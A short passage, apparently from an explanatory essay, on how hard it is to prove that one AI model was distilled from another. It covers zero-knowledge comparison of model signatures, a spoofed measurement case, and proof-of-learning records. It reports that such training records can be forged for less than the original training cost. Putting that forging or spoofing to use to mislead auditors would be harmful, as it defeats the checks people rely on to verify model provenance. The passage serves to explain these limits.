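Even the third tier would address only the owner's half of the dilemma. With the suspect's cooperation, it could prove that two signatures were close without revealing either model's weights, but it couldn't show what the suspect had trained on or that copying had caused the closeness. In Coslett's apparent spoof, an accurate measurement would have shown a student approaching a model that wasn't its teacher, and a zero-knowledge proof would have certified that result.

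An accused company would need evidence about the whole training process to prove its innocence. A dataset isn't enough, because the company could leave out the harvested text. Liu and colleagues discuss proof-of-learning, in which a developer saves intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them so that a judge can repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating it would be very expensive for a large model, and other researchers have shown how to forge such records for less than the original training cost.
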